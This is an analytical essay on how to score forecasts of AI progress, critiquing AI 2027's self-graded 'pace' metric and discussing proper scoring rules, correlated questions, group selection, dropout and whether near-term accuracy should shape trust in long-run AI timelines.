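Part of the change came from revisions to the list of metrics. The authors dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They also began estimating AI's effect on research speed separately for public and internal models. Dropping old predictions makes sense if the aim is to measure the current pace, but it makes the February and August figures hard to compare. For example, if five categories had paces of 20%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%, their average would be 66%. Dropping the first would raise the average to about 78% without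 any faster progress in AI.

Nobody can directly observe *uplift*, the authors' term for how many times faster AI makes software research. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The authors then decided that their starting estimate of uplift had been too high.

Suppose a forecaster believes uplift is 1.3 and predicts it will be 1.5 a year later. She then learns that it started at 1.1, and estimates it has now reached 1.34. It has risen by 0.24, which is more than the 0.2 she predicted. But measured from her original estimate of 1.3, the pace is only (1.34 − 1.3)/0.2 = 20% of what she predicted.

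Something similar happened in the February grading, which gave uplift a pace of 17%. One of the scenario's authors says in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the figure is low mostly because of this change of mind about the level of uplift, not its rate of growth. In a reply to another reader, the AI Futures Project says the method "arguably" grades the scenario too harshly.

### Capabilities, revenue and the story itself

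| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Length of coding task AI completes with 80% success | Two possible curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

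The capability grade depends on which of two curves counts as the prediction. The authors' forecasting model produced one curve for coding tasks, but the graph they published with the scenario contained an error and showed a faster one. Actual progress matched the model's curve and was a third slower than the published one.

Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, so the scenario came much closer on this than the AI Digest panel did.

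Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI agents appeared as personal assistants and struggled to attract users, as the scenario described. But some of these predictions were easy. The authors admit that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

They judged the mid-2026 chapter more harshly in August. They saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, and they did not think OpenAI or Anthropic had the security that the scenario gives OpenBrain. Their largest numerical miss was on public concern about AI. They wondered whether they had picked a poor survey question, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader answered that this impression came from the kind of people the authors talk to. One author conceded that outsiders should trust the chosen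 metric over the team's impressions, but argued that public awareness does not affect how fast AI improves and perhaps should not have counted.

Some predictions have no clear test. A commenter on a forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can confirm a claim like "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong.

One outside check was more favourable than the authors' own. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and called this about a month behind. The scenario was only six months old, so a one-month delay means that events had covered five months of the story in six, a pace of about 83%.

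### Why a pace is not a proper score

Unlike a proper score, a pace doesn't depend on the probabilities a forecaster gave. If one person is 90% sure that a benchmark score will reach at least 80% and another thinks it could land anywhere between 50% and 95%, they may still write the same number into a scenario and get the same pace, with no credit for the one who admitted more uncertainty.

Averaging also lets errors cancel. If one quantity grows at 0.5 times the predicted speed and another at 1.5 times the predicted speed, the average pace is exactly 1, although both predictions were wrong. Brier scores and quantile losses can't cancel this way because they are never negative.

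The authors have said that *AI 2027* moved faster than their median forecasts, although its timing was close to the single year that most of them thought most likely. In August 2026, Lifland recalled that his median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, whereas the scenario has one in March 2027. If AI had progressed as his median implied, the scenario's 23 months of progress would have taken about 63 months, which is 37% of the scenario's pace. A pace of 65% is therefore faster than Lifland expected, even though it looks like evidence that he was too optimistic.

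A scenario also combines many events, so the whole can be unlikely even if each event is reasonable. For example, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals its fictional AI systems develop. Every specific alternative would have been unlikely too.

Finally, a pace doesn't show whether someone with longer timelines would have done better. Suppose the scenario predicted a gain of 10 points on some test, a sceptic predicted 5, and the actual gain was 6.5. The pace is 65%, but the sceptic was off by 1.5 points and the scenario by 3.5.

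### The case for and against self-grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo use the pace mainly as a forecasting tool. They write a detailed story, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and speed up or slow down the rest of the story to match. They can do this because they filled the scenario with specific numbers, and it gives them a separate check on their mathematical models. In August, this method led Kokotajlo to move his median date for automated coding one month earlier.

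Grading their own work has some advantages. The authors know what they meant by each prediction, and they published a spreadsheet of all their predictions so others can check the grading. They also reported results that made them look bad, including the error in their graph.

Still, they chose which predictions to count, how to group them and when to replace one. They also estimated some of the outcomes, such as uplift. Even honest choices like these can skew the result in their favor. In August they acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased" when choosing numbers for their models, though they tried not to look at the results first. Outside analyses are not always fully independent either. For example, Epoch AI wrote its report on the AI Digest survey with the AI Futures Project.

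Naam uses different data and reaches a very different verdict. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the scenario with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their daily work. He finds that the length of task AI completes with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implies. The AI 2027 authors had measured the same ability with METR's benchmark tasks, which are tidier than real research.

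### Dates that keep moving

Besides the scenario, the authors publish their timelines as probability distributions, which researchers could score properly. In August they gave dates for an *automated coder*, an AI system so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
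| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates will be hard to score because the definition depends on a choice that no company is likely to face. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they won't apply if governments or companies deliberately slow it down.

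The authors revise their dates often. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than their earlier model had. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Frequent revision is good practice, but anyone scoring these forecasters has to decide in advance which version to score.

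The largest revision came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*, or about 1.26 times the scenario's pace (24/19) on this one measure.

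Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If the estimate is right, his Brier score on this question is at least 0.92 and his logarithmic score at least 3.2, both very poor. He would have badly underestimated the speed of progress, even though his timelines were the shortest in the group.

That condition is far from certain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence from their report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

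The update's authors all now expect that an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that many people were making revisions they should have made earlier, since AI companies had already described their rapid internal progress.

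### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, published forecasts on her blog of several quantities for the end of that year, with medians and ranges.

| Quantity | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI completes half the time, as measured by METR | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
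| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Americans optimistic about AI minus those pessimistic | −10 points | +4 points | +8 points |

Quantile loss uses all three numbers. If revenue turned out to be $200 billion, her losses would be 0.2 × 140 = 28, 0.5 × 90 = 45 and 0.2 × 100 = 20, an average of 31. If she had given $150 billion as her 80th percentile, the last loss would have been 0.8 × 50 = 40 and the average about 38. Her wider range would score better, while a pace calculated from her median would be the same either way.

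She also named five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026, such as organising a child's birthday party, and five that it probably would not be able to do, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. She was about 80% confident in each. If eight of the ten turn out as she expects, her average Brier score will be (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16.

For more extreme events, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year and a 0.5% chance that humans would permanently lose control of some AI systems. She counted AI research as almost fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. Most people with short timelines do not publish such precise probabilities for events they consider unlikely.

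Self-grading remains a problem even with a proper scoring rule. Some of her tasks would be expensive to test, so she plans to rely on friends who know AI well to judge them. Others depend on her own taste, such as whether an AI-written game is as good as one she admires. Her employer, METR, also produces the figure for software tasks, and she noted that it would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. An outside judge could settle most of these questions without changing her forecasts or the scoring rule.

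### Choosing people after a success

People pay attention to *AI 2027* partly because of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years of AI. OpenAI hired him a year after it came out. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that the essay could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". But Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so his praise is not an independent grade. An independent grader would list every claim in the essay before checking any of them, and compare each with what other well-informed people expected in 2021.

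Even a very accurate essay would be weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because people noticed Kokotajlo after he succeeded. Suppose 200 people write five-year predictions about AI. Five of them are highly skilled and each have a 40% chance of writing an impressive one, while the other 195 each have a 2% chance. On average, two skilled people and about four lucky ones will succeed, so someone picked from the successes has only about a one-in-three chance of being highly skilled. That is far better than the 2.5% chance for someone picked at random, but not enough to trust their next prediction on reputation alone.

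The fairest test uses only the forecasts a person makes after being singled out. For Kokotajlo, those include *AI 2027* and the dates he has published since. He could add little to his record while at OpenAI, which limited what he could say in public. Lifland's reputation has a different basis. Alexander describes him as a superforecaster who ranks first on RAND's forecasting initiative. Luck is less likely to put someone at the top of a ranking that covers many questions.

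## How the choice of group and questions changes the result

Six projects have collected forecasts that bear on short AI timelines, and no two formed groups, asked questions and scored answers in the same way. The table compares seven cases because the 2022 tournament appears twice, once for each way its organisers divided the participants.

| Case | Participants | Selection question and cut-off | Group sizes | Questions | Score | Groups fixed before outcomes? |
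|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Volunteers | Year of 50% chance of HLMI; 2030 or earlier | About half of 421 people on each side | Five capability questions | Method unpublished, probably relative to the panel | Answers yes, cut-off unclear |
| AI Impacts surveys | Authors at machine-learning venues | HLMI date; no cut-off | Whole panels of 352 and 738 | 32 capability milestones | Median date too early or too late | No groups |
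| 2022 tournament, by recruitment | Superforecasters and domain experts | Past accuracy or profession | 89 and 80 | 38 questions on AI, weapons and climate | Standardised accuracy | Yes |
| 2022 tournament, by concern | The same people | Risk from AI; most and least concerned | Drawn from 169 | 45 shorter-run indicators | None; forecasts compared with each other | No outcomes used |
| 2023 adversarial collaboration | Invited opponents | Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100; roughly 1% and 10% | 11 and 11 | Capability and societal questions due by 2030 | Value of information; accuracy later | Yes |
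| LEAP | Invited experts, superforecasters and a public sample | Panel-vote question on AGI; no cut-off yet | 339 experts, undivided | Capability, societal and panel-vote questions | Brier score, quantile loss, squared error | No timeline groups yet |
| *AI 2027* authors | Named advocates | None; known for short timelines | Five | Capability and societal predictions | Pace of progress | Yes |

The AI Digest case is the only one in which researchers sorted people by their timelines and then scored them, but Epoch AI does not say whether it chose 2030 before or after seeing the scores.

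### Six forecasters and three rules

An invented panel shows how much these choices can matter. Six people give their HLMI timelines and forecast two things for the end of next year: the best AI score on a hard test (the capability question) and the combined annual revenue of the leading AI companies (the societal question).

| Forecaster | Median year for HLMI | Chance by end of 2030 | Test score | Revenue |
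|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2028 | 70% | 95% | $110 billion |
| Omar | 2029 | 60% | 85% | $90 billion |
| Petra | 2030 | 50% | 70% | $40 billion |
| Rafael | 2033 | 20% | 60% | $80 billion |
| Sofia | 2045 | 30% | 95% | $90 billion |
| Tariq | 2060 | 5% | 50% | $60 billion |

Researchers could define the short-timeline group in at least three ways:

- Median year of 2030 or earlier: Nadia, Omar and Petra.
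- At least a 25% chance by the end of 2030: Nadia, Omar, Petra and Sofia.
- The third of the panel with the earliest medians: Nadia and Omar.

Anyone with a median of 2030 or earlier gives at least a 50% chance by 2030, so the 25% rule always includes everyone who meets the median rule. But the people it adds don't necessarily have the next-earliest medians. It adds Sofia but not Rafael, although her median is 12 years later than his.

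Whether someone is in the earliest third depends on who else is on the panel. If three people with medians of 2027 joined, they would make up the earliest third of the nine, and Nadia and Omar would drop out even though their forecasts hadn't changed. The earliest third also covers different dates on different panels. Half of the AI Digest respondents answered 2030 or earlier, so everyone in that panel's earliest third did. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only about 15% of the people asked for a year gave an HLMI date that early, so the earliest third would include people who gave later dates.

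Suppose the best test score turns out to be 70% and revenue $100 billion. The next table gives the average distance between forecasts and outcomes, where lower is better. This distance is twice the quantile loss for a median.

| Rule | Test: short-timeline group | Test: everyone else | Revenue: short-timeline group | Revenue: everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median by 2030 | 13.3 points | 18.3 points | $26.7 billion | $23.3 billion |
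| At least 25% by 2030 | 16.3 points | 15.0 points | $22.5 billion | $30.0 billion |
| Earliest third | 20.0 points | 13.8 points | $10.0 billion | $32.5 billion |

Under the median rule, people with short timelines forecast the test score more accurately than the others but revenue less accurately. Either of the other rules reverses both results for the same forecasts. Adding Sofia to the group is enough to reverse them, because she overestimated the test score by 25 points but came close on revenue. Removing Petra is also enough, because she got the test score exactly right but thought businesses would be slow to buy AI.

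The mix of questions matters as much as the rule. If nine questions were about AI tests and one was about revenue, the overall ranking would mostly reflect accuracy on the tests. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI tests but less accurate on climate technology.

### Why ten AI questions can count as two

Scores on different AI tests often rise for the same reason, such as a better training method or a larger model. In a year of fast progress, forecasters who predicted high scores therefore tend to be accurate on all the tests at once, and ten accurate forecasts from one person may be little better evidence of skill than a single one.

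*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes two simple cases. If all the events in a competition are perfectly correlated, they count as one event. If m events fall into separate blocks of b perfectly correlated events, they count as m/b events. Twelve AI tests in three blocks of four would therefore count as three.

Most real questions are only partly correlated. A common formula for that case is:

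effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. With 10 questions and r = 0.5, the effective number of questions is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5 ≈ 1.8.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n independent scores each have variance v, their average has variance v/n. If each pair of scores has a positive correlation r, their errors cancel less, and the average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the smaller number of independent scores whose average would have that same variance.

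| Questions | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Effective number if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between questions, asking 100 instead of 10 adds almost no information. Asking ten questions a year for three years would help much more. If the years were independent of each other, the 30 questions would be equivalent to about 5.5 independent ones.

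To compare the early and late groups, researchers need the correlation between the gap in their scores on one test and the gap on another, which indicates how likely the early group is to beat the late group on one test if it did so on the other. The projects have not published this correlation. Epoch AI notes that AI models' scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath are quite correlated with their scores on the other three AI Digest benchmarks, perhaps because all five partly measure the same underlying ability. However, some outcomes fell above the panel's median and others below it, so high forecasts were not always more accurate.

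If r were 0.5, the five benchmarks would count as about 1.7 independent benchmarks. The AI Digest section gives an interval of −0.17 to +0.31 standard deviations for the long-run gap between the timeline groups. That interval assumes that the benchmarks are independent and uses an illustrative amount of variation between them. With r = 0.5, it widens to about −0.27 to +0.42.

#### How an overconfident forecaster can finish first

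Frongillo and colleagues also give an example that closely resembles a fast or slow year for AI. Suppose each year is equally likely to be fast or slow, and nobody can tell which in advance. AI has a 75% chance of passing each test's threshold in a fast year and a 25% chance in a slow year. The best forecast before the year begins is 50% for every test.

| Forecast for every test | Expected Brier score, fast year | Expected Brier score, slow year | Average |
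|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The person who says 50% has the best average, but with enough tests will almost certainly come second every year to one of the two overconfident forecasters. Adding more tests in the same year makes this more certain.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that forecasters can deliberately exploit questions whose outcomes are linked. Someone forecasting US politics before a close presidential election could pick a winner and base every other forecast on that assumption. The results would be excellent about half the time and terrible otherwise, which gives a better chance of first place than honest forecasts do. People with short timelines may make the same kind of bet sincerely, by expecting one cause to raise every AI score.

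Standard significance tests assume that questions are independent, so they may overstate confidence in differences between forecasters. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the ForecastBench paper, acknowledges this limitation in its own tests.

### Who really belongs in the group

Answers to a selection question are noisy because people have to turn a vague hunch into a year, and many probably choose a round one such as 2030. A lot of AI Digest respondents may therefore have answered exactly 2030. If so, a cut-off of "before 2030" instead of "2030 or earlier" would have produced a much smaller early group.

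*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) shows how much rounding can affect forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and other forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change within 5, 10 and 25 years. They spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Dividing these forecasters at 5% would partly have separated those who rounded up to 10% from those who rounded down to zero.

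One defence of such comparisons is that putting people in the wrong group usually shrinks the gap between groups, as in the AI Impacts example, so any gap researchers still find is probably an underestimate. This defence does not apply when they find no gap, as in the AI Digest survey. It is better to ask each person twice, some weeks apart, and average the answers. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.6, about 60% of the variation in a single answer reflects lasting differences between people. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this rises to 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 75% for the average of two.

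Asking twice would not fix a question that measures the wrong thing, such as the LEAP question about vote shares that *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises. Both of a person's answers may reflect the same mixture of beliefs about AI and about the panel.

#### Profession and belief

People with short timelines may also be more likely to work on AI. Suppose AI specialists have an average score of +0.3 and everyone else has an average of −0.1, whatever their timelines. If 80% of the early group and 30% of the late group are specialists, their averages are:

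Early group: 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = +0.22

Late group: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × (−0.1) = +0.02

The early group scores 0.20 standard deviations better, although timelines do not affect accuracy in this example. Comparing specialists only with specialists, and others only with others, would remove the gap.

Whether expertise helps depends on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear proliferation specialists forecast proliferation better than other participants, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage on borders, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. So researchers can't assume that AI specialists who forecast AI test results well will also forecast revenue or jobs well.

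There are good reasons not to adjust for profession, though. Someone who only wants to know whose near-term forecasts to use doesn't need to know why the early group is more accurate. And if learning about AI causes people to shorten their timelines, adjusting for knowledge would remove part of what the researchers want to measure. Publishing the accuracy gap with and without the adjustment would serve both purposes.

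### People who leave or change their minds

Of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, 380 answered the RE-Bench question, but only 317 answered each of the questions on revenue and public concern. Epoch AI does not say how many people in each timeline group left each question unanswered.

Dropout distorts a comparison when it is related to accuracy. Suppose that 70 of the 100 people in an early group have an average score of +0.4 and the other 30 have an average of −1. The group's average is −0.02. If half of the less accurate people leave before the final questions, the average of those who remain is:

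(70 × 0.4 − 15 × 1) / 85 ≈ +0.15

The group seems to have improved, but its members are no better at forecasting than before.

Dropout is less serious if both groups lose similar people at similar rates, because the errors then largely cancel out. Researchers can check this by comparing the early scores of people who stayed with those of people who left. They can also score everyone on the questions they answered, which wastes less data than discarding anyone with a missing answer. Tetlock and colleagues had missing answers to about 7% of their questions and dropped the incomplete cases.

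People who stay on a panel may change their minds. Sarma and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. With a cut-off of 2028, he would have left the short-timeline group, although few people would call 2030 a long timeline.

Researchers could keep everyone in their original group, as medical researchers often do when patients switch treatments during a trial. This prevents people from joining the early group after a year of rapid AI progress. But it can also credit the early group with accurate forecasts that members made because they had abandoned its view. Suppose Petra enters the early group in 2026, decides in 2027 that progress has slowed, and then makes accurate low forecasts for 2028. Her score would still raise the early group's average.

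The cleanest test therefore scores only forecasts that people make when they answer the selection question. A second analysis could group people by their latest timeline before each new set of forecasts. That would test whether people who currently have short timelines are more accurate, and the comparison would still be valid if good forecasters changed their minds.

### Cut-offs chosen after the fact

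Using three rules for choosing the group and two questions gave six comparisons among the six invented forecasters. The short-timeline group was more accurate in three and less accurate in the other three. A researcher who saw all six before choosing what to publish could support either conclusion with real numbers.

The same problem can arise without any intention to mislead. Suppose a researcher divides a panel at 2028, 2030, 2032, 2035 and 2040, and calls a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If timelines were unrelated to accuracy and the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be:

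1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Neighbouring cut-offs put most people in the same groups, so the true chance is below 23% but still above 5%. Trying two scores and three sets of questions with each cut-off would raise it again.

The usual protection is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the results. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a preregistered 2018 study of long-range forecasts that the foundation commissioned. The researchers took the forecasts from a slightly different set of documents than planned, and readers can see the change because the plan was public.

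Researchers may not be able to choose a sensible cut-off year before they know what the panel believes, because 2030 might split one panel in half but leave only three people in the early group on another. They can instead fix a rule, such as "the earliest quarter of experts", or choose the year after they see the timelines but before any questions resolve. They could also publish the result for every reasonable cut-off, so readers can see whether it depends on a particular one.

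Tetlock and colleagues similarly recalculated their scores for disputed outcomes, first as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, and then as if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had done so too. The proliferation specialists stayed ahead in both versions, so their advantage did not depend on those outcomes.

Epoch AI's choice of 2030 as the cut-off is less suspicious than it might be, because 2030 was the panel's median answer, an obvious place to divide people, and the result was not significant (p = 0.39). Researchers who search for a cut-off that gives a striking result rarely publish a p-value that high. A plan fixed in advance would matter much more for a future study that reports a clear win for either side.

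### Should near-term accuracy change whom we trust about the long run?

Suppose a study avoids all these problems and finds that people with short timelines forecast the next two years more accurately. Forecasting researchers disagree about whether that should make anyone trust their dates for HLMI.

#### The case for trusting accurate forecasters

Forecasting skill tends to last. AI Impacts reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters, the top 2% of participants, kept that status from one year to the next in the tournament that first identified them. Very few would have done so if the rankings had been pure luck.

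Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists predicted nuclear proliferation better than other forecasters over a period as long as 25 years. On borders, where expertise gave no advantage, errors grew about two and a half times faster with time. This suggests that people who understand a subject well enough to beat others in the short run may keep some of that advantage in the long run.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* adds a little evidence from AI. It found that the accuracy of the site's combined forecasts did not depend on the time between a question's close and its resolution. However, the analysis could include only questions that had already resolved, so it provides no evidence about forecasts for the 2040s.

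The more general argument is Bayesian. If someone's view of AI leads to better predictions than rival views do, that view becomes more likely to be right, and so do its long-run implications. Years of accurate forecasts should also provide at least some information about a person's judgement. Long-run forecasts can't be checked until it is too late to use them, so even weak evidence about who makes better ones is worth having.

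#### The case against

Sarma and colleagues argue that someone can be well calibrated on clear short-term questions and poorly calibrated on vague long-term ones. A person can often forecast next year's score on a test by extending a trend, but to forecast HLMI they have to judge whether the trend will last for many years and whether the tests measure the right abilities.

The record of past predictions gives little reason to trust anyone's AI timeline. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 timeline predictions, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, though this result concerns forecasts of risk, not timelines.

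Even when some people are clearly more accurate, their record may not settle a long-run disagreement. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked for estimates of the chance of nuclear war.

| Nuclear war within | Proliferation specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists got better scores because no nuclear war happened in the first 25 years. But the two groups gave almost the same forecasts for 50 and 100 years, so their scores for the first 25 years don't help anyone choose between higher and lower estimates for those longer periods.

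If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Forecasters who give a low chance to a rare event, such as a nuclear war or a sudden AI breakthrough, may have a good record only because the event has not happened yet.

#### What would make a track record informative

Much of the disagreement is about whether the two sides' long-run beliefs lead to different near-term forecasts. If they do, the results should change people's minds, and how much depends on how independent the questions are.

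Suppose an undecided reader starts with a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the short-timeline view of AI is right, then sees ten test results that are each, on average, 1.5 times as likely on that view as on the alternative. If the results are independent, they multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, which raises the probability to 94%. If their average correlation is 0.5, they count as only 1.8 independent results and multiply the odds by about 1.5^1.8 ≈ 2.1, which raises the probability to 34%.

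So a good year for the short-timeline view should raise the reader's confidence in it, but by far less than ten successes might suggest. Even this smaller increase is justified only if the tests measure progress towards HLMI.

When more of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether participants who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over five to eight. Karger and colleagues had named slow feedback as one of the main obstacles to forecasting catastrophic risks, and this test faces the same obstacle because its results will come eight years after the tournament.

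Tetlock and colleagues think more data alone won't end such disputes, because each side can explain away results it dislikes. They propose *reputational bets*, in which opponents state publicly and in advance how much a particular result would change their minds. Suppose Tariq gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2035 and Nadia gives it 90%. He might agree to raise his estimate to 20% if people with short timelines are at least 0.2 standard deviations more accurate over the next three years. She might agree to lower hers to 75% if they are less accurate by the same amount. If both refuse to change their estimates, neither can later claim that their side's accuracy proves them right about HLMI.
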